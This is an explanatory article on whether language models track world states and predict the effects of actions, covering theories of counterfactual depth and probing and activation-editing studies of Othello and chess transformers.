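# Evidence that language models track world states and predict the effects of actions

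## States, actions and counterfactual depth

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to sequences of text and uses them to produce more text. Developers train these programs on huge collections of writing. The trained programs can answer questions, write code and operate other software. Researchers disagree about whether a language model uses only patterns in the words or also keeps track of the situation the words describe, such as who holds a key or where a bishop stands, and predicts how an action would change that situation.

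Whether a language model predicts the effects of actions or only continues text plausibly matters to anyone who wants it to plan. It also matters for some theories of consciousness, which give a central place to counterfactual depth, the extent to which a system represents what would follow from actions it has not taken. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, equates consciousness with subjective experience, so that a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being.

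### How a language model works

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. After an enormous number of repetitions, developers usually train the model further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs.

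Most current language models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a long list of numbers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and recomputes the list, and the final list determines the probabilities for the next token. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The weights stay the same from one text to the next, but the activations depend on the text, so a model's record of the current situation must be in the activations or in the text itself. The small transformers trained on board games in *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) have eight layers and 512 numbers per token, while commercial models are far larger.

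To write, the model selects a token, the software appends it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text, so output becomes input. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, liken this to a person who cannot tell their own actions from outside influences. This loop also makes written reasoning useful, because a model that produces intermediate text before its answer can write "the key is now in my hand" and read the line later. A correct answer may therefore rest on a situation represented in the activations or on notes in the text, and distinguishing the two requires a carefully designed experiment.

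Next-token training makes no explicit reference to actions or their effects, but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that it can still teach a model about them, because so much writing describes events and their consequences. What the model has to predict depends on where the text breaks off. After "she turned the key and the door", the next words report the effect of an action. After "the door stood open, so someone must have", they report the action behind a change, and after "she wanted to get out, so she", they report a choice. Text therefore contains the material for learning about actions, but this doesn't establish whether a given network has learned a rule about doors or a habit of phrasing.

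Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates this with block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond makes no use of it. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers make an activation edit. They change the activations during a run, for instance so that the probe's prediction switches from "door locked" to "door open", and check whether the network's output changes to match.

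### A room with a box, a key and a door

Take a room with a locked door and a closed box that has the key inside. Three facts describe it: whether the box is open, where the key is, and whether the door is open. Together they form the state, meaning everything about the situation that matters for what can happen next. The colour of the box is no part of the state, since nothing that can happen depends on it. An action is something an agent can do in the room, in this case open the box, take the key or try the door. The transition function T(s, a) gives the next state when the agent takes action a in state s. Here it is for the three states on the way to the open door:

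| State s | Open the box | Take the key | Try the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box closed, key in box, door locked | box open | no change | no change |
| Box open, key in box, door locked | no change | key in hand | no change |
| Box open, key in hand, door locked | no change | no change | door open |

Only three of the nine entries change the state. A predictor that always answered "no change" would be right on six of the nine without using any information about keys, so next-state prediction accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the test cases involve a change.

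State tracking means keeping an accurate account of the current state as actions and events accumulate. After reading "Ann opened the box and took the key", a reader should conclude that the box is open and Ann has the key. Action-conditioned prediction starts from a state and a specified action and predicts the next state. A rollout is a chain of these predictions, each starting from the state predicted before it. For example, a rollout might predict the results of opening the box, taking the key and trying the door, ending in a state where the door is open. A mistake at the first step can make every later prediction wrong.

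Zhu's definitions allow for two complications in real situations. The result of an action may be uncertain, in which case the transition function gives a probability for each possible next state. The agent may also see only part of the state, as when somebody walks into the room, sees a closed box and has to infer what is in it. Action-conditioned prediction can therefore target either the next state or the next observation, and a system may be good at one and poor at the other.

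### Two meanings of "world model"

Researchers use "world model" in two senses. In work on the internals of neural networks, Chawla and colleagues define it as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. In reinforcement learning, it usually means a model of dynamics, which takes a state and an action and gives the result. Zhu adopts a definition broad enough to cover both. This is convenient for a survey, but it means that "the network has a world model" can be true in one sense and false in the other.

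In the room example, a network represents the current state if its activations encode the bottom row of the table after it reads the sentence about Ann. A network that also models how actions change states can use that row to predict that trying the door would open it and that opening the box again would do nothing.

Tracking states and predicting the effects of actions are related. Chawla and colleagues define each of their games by a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal, and an update rule, or transition function, that turns a board and a move into the next board. They vary the update rule between games, so the same list of moves leads to different boards. A network therefore cannot represent the right board unless it has somehow learned what the moves in the list do. But it might get every board right and still compute nothing about the moves that nobody chose, which are the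 ones that matter for counterfactual depth.

Models that learn how scenes tend to continue differ in a similar way from models that predict what a particular action would do. Zhu calls the first kind passive. If someone is holding the key, a passive model trained on many scenes of people leaving the room might predict that the door will soon be open. This prediction would usually be right, but it would be the same if the person had just decided to sit down, because it doesn't depend on which action the person chooses.

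### Temporal and counterfactual depth

The idea of depth comes from predictive processing, a theory that the brain perceives using a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden causes in the world produce sensory signals. *A predictive processing theory of sensorimotor contingencies*, by the neuroscientist Seth (2014), uses this theory to explain why a person who sees only the front of a tomato experiences a solid object with a back. Seth proposes that the generative model also covers how the signals would change if the person moved their eyes or walked round the table, "even if those actions are not performed". A model is counterfactually rich if it covers many such actions and counterfactually poor if it covers few. On this account, a painted pipe looks like a picture because no movement of the viewer would reveal its far side. A reply, *Counter-factual mathematics of counterfactual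 predictive models* (Otworowska, Kwisthout and van Rooij, 2014), remarked that Seth had set the detailed mathematics aside. Seth's paper therefore defines richness in words but gives no way to measure it.

Seth wanted to explain presence, the quality of seeming to belong to the real world. The paper's main test case is synaesthesia, in which a letter or a sound may bring on an experience of colour. These colours can be vivid without seeming to be part of the real world, and Seth proposes that the models behind them are counterfactually poor. They are still experiences, so it would be a mistake to read the paper as making counterfactual richness a condition for all experience.

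*Am I Self-Conscious?* (Friston, 2018) makes a claim of that kind. Friston, a neuroscientist, is the main author of the free energy principle, which describes every living thing as keeping itself in its characteristic states by avoiding surprise. Surprise here means how improbable a sensation is under the organism's model. This description fits viruses too, so Friston distinguishes conscious creatures by how far ahead their models reach. The effects of an action come after the action, so a system that infers them must have a model of the future. Friston calls the length of time the model covers its temporal thickness or depth. The further ahead it reaches, the more outcomes are possible, and this branching is counterfactual depth. In the room, there are three one-step sequences of actions, nine of two steps and 27 of three steps, and exactly one of the 27 opens the door. *Conscious active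 inference I*, a later paper in the same tradition, describes depth by both how much time and how many trajectories the agent can consider.

Commenting on a later paper of Seth's, Friston suspects that Seth uses "counterfactual" in a wider sense that covers rival hypotheses about what is causing the present sensations. Friston reserves the word for what has not yet happened. In Seth's 2014 paper the counterfactuals do concern the results of possible actions, so the two views are closer there. They still differ in emphasis, because Seth is interested in the number of alternatives, many of which may be a single glance away, whereas for Friston that number grows as one looks further ahead.

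In *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) use three imaginary creatures modelled on the bacterium *E. coli* to distinguish anticipating the future from counterfactual depth. The simplest swims on while the concentration of nutrients rises and tumbles in a random new direction when it falls. The second has an internal clock and has learned that nights are cold, so it slows its metabolism before the temperature drops. It anticipates the future from an internal model, and can do so even against the evidence of its senses on a warm evening, but it cannot compare courses of action. The third simulates what it would sense if it swam on or tumbled, under strong or weak sunlight, and acts on the comparison. Corcoran and colleagues ascribe counterfactual depth only to this third creature. They also allow its counterfactuals to be about the past, such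 as how an earlier decision might have gone otherwise, which Friston's definition leaves out. They propose counterfactual depth as the mark of cognition and make no claim about consciousness.

A language model could be like the creature with the clock. It often predicts what comes next very well, but it can predict what usually comes next without making a separate prediction for each action an agent could take.

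### How active inference scores a policy

Active inference is the part of Friston's theory that deals with action, and it turns the comparison of alternatives into arithmetic. A policy, in this literature, is a sequence of actions under consideration. (In reinforcement learning the same word means a rule that maps what the agent has seen so far to its next action.) The agent gives each policy π a score, the expected free energy G, and favours policies with low scores. For a single future moment the score is

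$$G(\pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,P(o)\,\big] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\big[\,H[P(o \mid s)]\,\big]$$

and for a longer plan one adds up the moments. Q(o | π) is the probability of each observation o if the agent follows the policy, and P(o) is the probability the agent's preferences assign to it. The first term, which Corcoran and colleagues call risk, measures how far the predicted observations depart from the preferred ones. The second term is ambiguity. It takes the states the policy is likely to lead to and averages how uncertain the observation would be in each.

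Suppose the agent in the room prefers to see the door open, with P = 0.9 for open and 0.1 for shut, and the lock jams one time in five. Fetching the key and then trying the door opens it with probability 0.8, so the risk is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1), about 0.04. Trying the door without the key always leaves it shut, so the risk is ln(1/0.1), about 2.30. If the light is on and the agent can see the door, ambiguity is zero in both cases and fetching the key has the much lower score. In complete darkness, the agent is equally likely to perceive the door as open or shut, whatever its actual state. Both policies then score about 1.20, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. A policy that starts by switching on the light restores the lower score, so the formula gives value to actions that only provide information.

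Computing Q(o | π) involves counterfactuals because the agent must do it even for policies it will never carry out. Corcoran and colleagues stress that expected free energy arises only when an agent evaluates policies. Ordinary variational free energy, a computable stand-in for surprise, requires only information about the past and present, and it is enough for their two simpler creatures.

### Encoding the alternatives and weighing them

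Accounts differ on what a system must do with its counterfactual predictions. For Seth, it is enough that the generative model encodes them. Action is "not constitutively necessary" for presence, and a person can experience an object as present without any urge to walk round it. Friston also requires the system to use its predictions to choose actions. A conscious system, on his account, can "simulate multiple futures, under different actions, and select the action" with the least surprising outcome. Corcoran and colleagues, writing about cognition, likewise require the agent to evaluate its policies. *Extending the predictive mind* also makes selecting actions in the light of such predictions central to how intelligent agents work.

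This disagreement has practical consequences for language models. A language model might correctly answer that trying the door without the key achieves nothing, then try the door anyway when it has to act. Under Friston's definition, this knowledge would not count because it did not guide the action. Under Seth's, it might, but this is uncertain because he requires counterfactual predictions to be an explicit part of the model used in perception. The original papers are about brains and do not settle whether a network that produces a prediction only when asked has encoded it beforehand.

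### Four requirements

From these definitions one can derive four requirements that a system would have to meet:

1. It keeps the current state right as events accumulate.
2. Given that state and an action, it predicts the effect.
3. Its predictions differ, and differ correctly, between actions open in the same state.
4. Its predictions help determine which action it takes.

The list is a way of ordering the evidence, and none of the theorists sets it out. Roughly, Seth's notion of a counterfactually rich model requires every item on the list except the influence on choice. Friston adds that requirement, as do Corcoran and colleagues.

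A model could predict the outcomes of actions in ordinary stories without distinguishing between the actions, because texts mostly report sensible behaviour. People who hold a key usually try the door, so a model could learn to predict an open door whenever somebody has the key, whatever that person does. To detect this, a test has to hold the state fixed and vary the action, including actions that few people would take. The test also has to specify whether the system observes the action or performs it. Seeing a stranger try the door suggests that the stranger has the key, but a system that decides to try the door learns nothing from that decision about whether it has the key itself.

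Whether predictions influence an agent's choices is harder to establish. An agent holding a key may try the door because it predicted the result, or because that is what characters with keys do, and its behaviour would look the same in either case. Corcoran and colleagues discuss this problem in animals and advise against attributing counterfactual inference to a creature when a simpler mechanism explains its behaviour. Successful action can still be evidence of prediction, and there is a proof that agents that reliably reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of their environment. Failures also need careful interpretation. Millière and Buckner observe that psychologists often attribute a person's mistake to limits of memory or attention rather than to a missing ability, and that the same explanation may sometimes be right for a language model.

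A system that met all four requirements would not necessarily be conscious, even according to the theories that supply them. Friston describes inference about "my future" by a system that acts to keep itself in existence. For self-consciousness, he adds a model that can tell self from other. *What Is Consciousness?*, a review of theories in this family, says they treat consciousness as a biological form of inference, and reports one proposal that requires enough counterfactual depth for the organism to model itself. *An Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) of Consciousness* holds that generative models, unlike consciousness, are nearly universal among living systems. It proposes that the difference lies in how a nervous system integrates information and makes it widely available.

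Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2023 that a language model's outputs are actions, because they affect the world, but that the model mostly had no way to perceive their effects. Tools and interactive tasks have since narrowed this gap between acting and perceiving within a single session, because the model can issue a command and read the result. Kulveit and colleagues were most concerned about the gap over a longer period, between what a model does after release and what its successors learn in training.

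## Board states read and edited inside game-playing models

Board games are a good way to test whether a language model tracks the current state correctly, because a researcher can work out the true state after every move and compare it with the network's activations. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed training transformers on written records of chess games and used short prompts to find out what their predictions implied about the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used a simpler game, Othello, and looked for the board in the network's activations rather than its outputs. Their network, Othello-GPT, became the most widely discussed example of a language model with a world model, meaning here an internal representation of the current state.

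### Why a list of moves does not show the board

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player may place a disc only where it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips the trapped discs to their own colour.

In the games that Li and colleagues used, Black starts with discs on D4 and E5 and White with discs on D5 and E4. Suppose a game begins E3, D3, C5. Black's disc on E3 traps E4, which turns black. White's disc on D3 traps D4, which turns white. Black's disc on C5 then traps D5 along the row and D4 along a diagonal, and both turn black. The disc on D4 has changed colour twice in three moves, although "D4" can never appear in the record of a game, because the four central squares are full from the start.

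Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a reader of a chess record can often tell from the moves alone that a black knight stands on a certain square, whereas in Othello a disc that Black placed three moves ago may since have turned white. Finding out who holds an Othello square such as D4 therefore means working through the moves and their effects.

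### Training Othello-GPT and decoding its board

Li and colleagues generated 20 million training games by choosing legal moves at random, so the games contained no strategy. They trained an eight-layer transformer, starting from random weights, to predict each move from the moves before it. Each token stood for one of the 60 playable squares. Nothing in the input indicated that there was a board, that B4 lies next to C4 or that discs have colours.

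On new games, the trained network's most probable move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. A network trained on only about 140,000 human championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data. The network trained on the remaining games still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time. Its training data may have included some of the test positions, since different orders of moves can lead to the same position, but it did not include the test sequences.

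The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe scores each of the three answers with a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in an activation, then picks the answer with the highest score. These probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer. The error rate of non-linear probes, which were small neural networks with one hidden layer, fell to 1.7% at the seventh layer but stayed above 25% when the activations came from an untrained network.

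Non-linear probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares that had held their contents for some time, but not too long, and less accurate just after a change. Li and colleagues inferred that a period of uncertainty follows a change before the network updates its record of the square. Averaging accuracy over all squares partly hides this drop, because most squares stay the same from one move to the next.

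### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether the network uses the decoded board, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe reported a different colour for one square, while leaving the list of moves alone. If x is the activation and L measures how far the probe's answer is from the desired board, each step of the edit is

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

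where α sets the size of the step. This is the same procedure that trains a network, except that it adjusts the activation and leaves all the weights as they are. The researchers edited the activations at the latest move, starting at a middle layer and continuing through every layer after it. A single edit didn't last. In one example the next layer restored the original colour, because it also drew on information from earlier layers and moves, and the new colour held only after several edits in a row.

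They then took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal squares included and the legal squares missing. Each wrong square therefore counts as two errors. The predictions contained 2.68 errors on average without an edit and 0.12 with one, or about one wrong square in every 17 boards. In a second set of 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered boards, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Memorised continuations can't easily explain this result, because the network had not been trained on any sequence of moves leading to those boards.

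### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. The network's activations encode whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and only indirectly encode its color.

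A linear probe can fail to read a disc's colour even when the activations contain enough information to work it out. Suppose they contain a number m, which is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("yours"), and a number p, which is +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black exactly when the product of m and p is +1. A non-linear probe can compute this product, but a linear probe can only add the two numbers with fixed weights, and no weights give the right colour in all four cases. A linear probe can still tell "mine" from "yours", because that requires only m.

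About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on about 76% of squares. This accounts for the performance of the older linear black-or-white probes, which reached 75% when Nanda and colleagues retrained them. The table gives accuracy per square at the best layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
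|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | 73.3% | 79.6% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | 74.6% | 98.3% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty (Nanda and colleagues) | 37.0% | 99.6% |

The contrast in the bottom row makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is, because the control probe seems to have learned very little. Its 37% accuracy is close to random guessing among three answers, and always predicting "empty" would do better. A harder baseline in the same paper, which predicts the most common content of each square at each point in the game, scores 61.8%, still far below 99.6%.

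Linear probes also make editing simpler. Each answer for each square corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and moving the activation in that direction raises the score of that answer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,p_{\text{mine}}$$

Suppose a probe's scores for D4 are 1 for "mine", 6 for "yours" and −3 for "empty". If the "mine" vector has length one and is at right angles to the other two, adding eight times that vector to the model's activation raises the "mine" score to 9 and leaves the others unchanged, so the probe's prediction changes from "yours" to "mine".

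To see what this edit should do to the predicted moves, take the position after Black has opened with E3. White is to move, so D5 is "mine" and D4, E3, E4 and E5 are "yours". Now change D4 to "mine". The edit should affect these empty squares:

| White's move | Before the edit | After the edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | legal | illegal | D4 is no longer an opposing disc to trap against D5 |
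| F2 | illegal | legal | E3 is now trapped between F2 and D4 |
| F3 | legal | legal | E4 is trapped between F3 and D5 in both cases |
| F4 | illegal | legal | E4 is now trapped between F4 and D4 |
| F5 | legal | legal | E5 is trapped between F5 and D5 in both cases |
| F6 | illegal | legal | E5 is now trapped between F6 and D4 |

Changing one disc should remove one move, add three and leave two as they were, along a column, a row and two diagonals. A habit of playing certain squares after E3 would not produce this pattern. Over 1,000 test cases, Nanda and colleagues reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 by adding vectors, slightly better than Li and colleagues did with more complicated edits. Nanda and colleagues could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" vector, which left an average of 0.02 errors.

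The network's activations also encode which discs the latest move turned over. Probes detected these flips with an F1 score of 97 out of 100, where F1 penalises both missed and false detections. Removing the "flipped" signal from one disc reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against the board on which that disc had not turned over. The flips are the difference between the previous board and the current one, so here the network computes an effect of an action that a player has already taken, as well as the resulting state.

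Late in a game, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. This begins around move 30 and becomes more common as the board fills up. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler methods may be enough when few squares are empty and most of them are playable. Editing the network's internal board still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The internal board therefore influences the predictions here too, though it may not be the only influence.

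### Chess records and the strength of the players

The Othello results came from networks trained on random games. Editing had worked poorly on the network trained on human games, so it was unclear whether networks form a clear representation of the board only when trained on artificial data. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human data set had been too small and trained two networks to read 16 million chess games from the website Lichess, one character at a time. The larger network, with 16 layers and 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. By the tenth turn, each of 100 sampled games had diverged from every game in the training data.

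A chess square can be empty or hold one of twelve kinds of piece. Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% in an untrained network, whose score presumably reflects how predictable many squares are. Accuracy per square can overstate accuracy on whole boards. If errors fell independently on the 64 squares, 99.6% accuracy would mean that about 77% of boards were entirely correct, and the smaller network's 99.1% would mean about 56%. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* proposes an algorithm by which a network of this kind computes the board.

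Karvonen edited the board by choosing a piece that the network was about to move and subtracting the vector for that piece on that square. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal on a board that lacked the piece, mostly because it still moved the missing piece. With the edit, 92.0% were legal. Some of this gain could come merely from suppressing that piece's moves, but the edit also affected where the network moved other pieces. When its moves were scored on the original board, the share that were legal fell from 99.9% to 85.4%, because it sometimes moved other pieces onto the square that the deleted piece still occupied there. The edit also had side effects, such as making the positions of other pawns less distinct, and later work suggests that chess probes may have little causal role.

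Human games, unlike random ones, can be used to test whether a network estimates player skill. Stronger players make different moves, so estimating their strength can help the network predict moves. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

This estimate affects how well the network plays. Starting games with 20 random moves reduced the larger network's score against Stockfish from 69.6% to 16.7%, and the probe classified 99.4% of such games as played by weak players. Karvonen averaged the activations from games between strong players, subtracted the average from games between weak ones, and added the difference to the network's activations, which raised the score to 43.2%. The network could compute better moves than it produced, and had apparently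 played badly in part because it was predicting how a game between weak players would continue.

### Smaller networks, other architectures and other rules

Even when a probe can decode the board from a network, editing that board may not change the network's predictions. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks with between one and eight layers. Even the one-layer network made legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could decode much of its board, but editing that board did not steer its predictions. In deeper networks, edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers of the eight-layer network, even though the probes were most accurate there and decoded an almost perfect board from the last layer. Hazineh and colleagues propose that the network finishes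 computing the board in the middle layers and uses it there, so the copy in the later layers is unused.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. Models previously trained on ordinary text often did worse, especially when they had few games to learn from. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Yuan and Søgaard infer that anticipating further moves is harder. This is puzzling, because once a model has added its first move to the list, it again has to predict only one move.

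They also compared the models' activations without probes, by finding a transformation that maps one model's activations onto another's. After the mapping, activations from different models had similarity scores between 0.69 and 0.97, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. This is evidence that different architectures learn something in common, but weaker evidence that they share a representation of the board. The compared models were trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games they still made illegal predictions between 24% and 38% of the time. Two models might also resemble each other because both encode the latest move or how far the game has progressed.

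*MetaOthello*, by Chawla and colleagues, separates the board from the list of moves more directly by varying the rules of the game. In one variant, a move flips only the two end discs of a trapped line, whereas ordinary Othello flips the whole line, so the same list of moves can produce different boards. *MetaOthello* trained each network on a mixture of both games. When a list of moves was legal in both, probes could recover the variant's board even on squares where the two boards differed, although less accurately as the game went on. The networks used largely the same directions for "mine" and "yours" in both games, and a probe trained on one game could edit the board of the other almost as well as that game's own probe.

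Which set of rules the network follows depends on a small part of it, around the fourth and fifth layers. In ambiguous positions, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just one of the two games. Chawla and colleagues could raise that share to 68% or lower it to 1% by editing this part of the network. The result is good evidence that the network has learned update rules and can apply different ones to the same moves. However, the two boards it keeps in ambiguous positions are conflicting representations of the current state, not predictions of what a future move would do.

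In another variant, trapped discs disappear from the board. Almost no long records in the training data are legal under both this rule and ordinary Othello, since only about 19 in every 20 million random games from the variant would still fit both at move 10. On such records, probes read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%. The network largely kept only one board unless the training data had regularly made both useful.

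### What probes and edits can establish

Because a probe learns from examples, a powerful one may compute the board itself rather than read it from the activations. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, was unimpressed by the first Othello paper for this reason. If the activations contained only a compressed copy of the move list, a strong enough non-linear probe could reconstruct the moves and work out the board from them. Non-linear probes did poorly on the untrained network, even though its activations also keep some information about the moves. This only partly answers the objection, because a trained network might store the moves in a more convenient form without computing the board. The linear probes changed Mitchell's mind, since they are too weak to play through a game of Othello. Mitchell and several collaborators then tried and failed to refute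 the result of Nanda and colleagues.

A control task measures how much a probe can learn on its own. The researcher replaces the true labels with arbitrary ones, for example by assigning a fixed random label to each pair of square and latest move, and trains the same kind of probe to predict them from the same activations. Because these labels have nothing to do with the game, success on them shows that the probe can memorise. A probe is informative if it does well on the real board and badly on the arbitrary labels. Another check is to train a probe on the move list itself. Chawla and colleagues did this with probes that identify which game a record came from, and found that the network's first four layers were no more informative than the raw list.

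A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. Probes that classified pieces as black or white had suggested that the model didn't represent the board in any simple form, but they failed because of the choice of labels. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions", and in settings less tidy than a board game, researchers may not know which labels to try. Yuan and Søgaard add that a probe may detect a property that merely correlates with the intended one, and that probing each square separately doesn't show how the squares fit together.

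Editing a model's internal board state shows whether the model uses it, which a probe cannot do, but the outcome depends on where and how strongly the researcher intervenes. When Karvonen edited a single layer of the smaller chess network, the success rate ranged from 7.7% to 85.5% depending on the layer. A strong edit may also push the activations into a range that never occurs in normal play, where the network's behaviour is weak evidence of how it usually works. The best evidence comes from edits with specific effects, as in the D4 example, where the right moves appear and disappear and the others stay the same. Even then, the edit shows only that the internal board state is one cause of the output, and there may be others.

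### A board computed by many local rules

The evidence that Othello-GPT has an internal board that affects its moves does not show how the network computes that board. In 2024 a group of student researchers examined individual neurons, the units that make up a layer, and concluded that the network relies on a "bag of heuristics". In one of their examples, which Mitchell cites, a neuron shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" when a player has just taken A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule doesn't depend on who held B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong. It also applies to only one place on the board, so the network needs other rules for the same pattern elsewhere. Many such rules, some of them contradictory, together produce a board that is nearly always right.

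The design of a transformer favours this kind of solution. A person following a game updates the previous board after each move. Nanda and colleagues note that to do the same, the network would need as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and it has eight. It also cannot reuse the finished board from the previous move because, as Beckmann and Queloz explain, a layer can read earlier positions in the text only at the same depth, before later layers have processed them. The network therefore has to reconstruct the board from the whole list of moves each time, in a few parallel steps.

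Mitchell holds that a world model should be abstract and easy to use as well as causally effective. Mitchell compares the bag of heuristics to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of planets by adding circles upon circles, and contrasts it with an orrery, a mechanical model in which the planets move around the sun. A person who knows the rules of Othello could immediately play on a ten-by-ten board, where rules tied to particular squares would help little.

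Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, measured how much of the network such rules describe. They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The researchers then switched off the neurons that respond when one pattern, such as a particular diagonal, makes a square playable. For squares outside the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its former value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.8% of cases where a different pattern did. The effect was specific but far from complete, so other mechanisms must also contribute.

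These results support the view that much of the network consists of local rules, but they also limit the objection. The neurons that simple rules describe best are in layers 5 and 6, where the network computes which moves are legal. Earlier layers, which compute the board state, appear to be more distributed, and Singh and colleagues cite other research that found circuits there for carrying changes of ownership from one move to the next. Many of the rules also take the contents of squares as their input. "F4 is playable if E4 is yours and D4 is mine" is a local rule, but it also correctly describes part of Othello, and a network can apply it only if it has some record of what is on E4 and D4.

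A collection of local rules can still implement a state. The table for the room with the box and the key lists each of nine results separately, and it is a valid transition function even though no general principle about locks connects the entries. Here, something represents the current state if it carries the right information and later computation uses it, and the probes and edits provide evidence for both. How the network computes the state matters more for how widely it succeeds. A general rule works in every position, while a collection of local rules may fail where too few of them apply or where several are wrong together.

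The error rate of 0.01% is an average over random games, so such failures can still occur. If the errors are evenly spread, the model makes about one illegal prediction every 170 games. Rare positions barely affect the average, so it does not establish that the model is sound, meaning that it never produces an illegal continuation after any legal sequence.

### The current board and the next one

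Li and colleagues' edits replaced the network's current board with boards that had not occurred, so in one sense its predictions were about counterfactual situations. The edits show that the network's output depends on the board state. Counterfactual depth instead concerns the results of actions available in the actual state.

Predicting legal moves in Othello requires some information about their effects, because a move is legal only if it would turn over at least one disc. After Black plays E3, the network cannot reliably predict that White may play F5 unless it has computed, in some form, that a disc there would trap at least one black disc. So for each empty square, the network produces roughly one bit of information about an unplayed move, namely whether it would turn over any discs. It does not need to compute which discs would turn over or what the board would look like afterwards.

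A researcher can obtain the next board by adding a move to the list, running the network again and decoding the result. E5 turns white if the added move is F5 but stays black if it is D3. In this way, the network and its probes together perform action-conditioned prediction for any legal move. But the researcher supplies the action, and the network treats it as part of the history. None of these experiments decoded both outcomes from the activations before either move was on the list.

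For such a test, researchers would train probes to read, after E3, what colour E5 would be if White played F5 and what colour it would be if White played D3. If the probes succeeded, researchers could edit these predicted boards to see whether they influence the network's output. There is little reason to expect predicted boards in a network trained on random games, because the consequences of a legal move don't affect how likely it is to come next. They would be more useful to a network that learns from strong players or plays to win, which is why researchers have searched for look-ahead in chess networks.

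## Output tests that look for a wrong or inconsistent world

A network can make legal moves almost every time and still represent the board incorrectly. Suppose that at the start of a chess game a network swaps two of White's pieces, representing the queen on a1 and a rook on d1. Neither piece can move until another piece makes way, so White has the same 20 legal moves as on the true board, and a test of the next move can't reveal the mistake. A later test could reveal it. For example, once White has pushed the b-pawn one square, a queen on a1 could move to b2, but a rook could not.

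Output tests look for such mistakes in what a model produces after carefully chosen histories, without examining its activations. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of Connect Four to show how misleading next-move accuracy can be. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because a column is rarely full. Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model that gets the set of legal next tokens exactly right after every history must get all longer continuations right too, though nearly perfect accuracy does not guarantee this.

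### Same state, same continuations

Vafa and colleagues consider worlds with a finite number of states, in which the current state and the action fix the next state. Two histories that end in the same state must allow the same continuations. Two histories that end in different states must differ in at least one continuation, although it may be a long one. (This follows from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, as long as the list of states contains no duplicates.)

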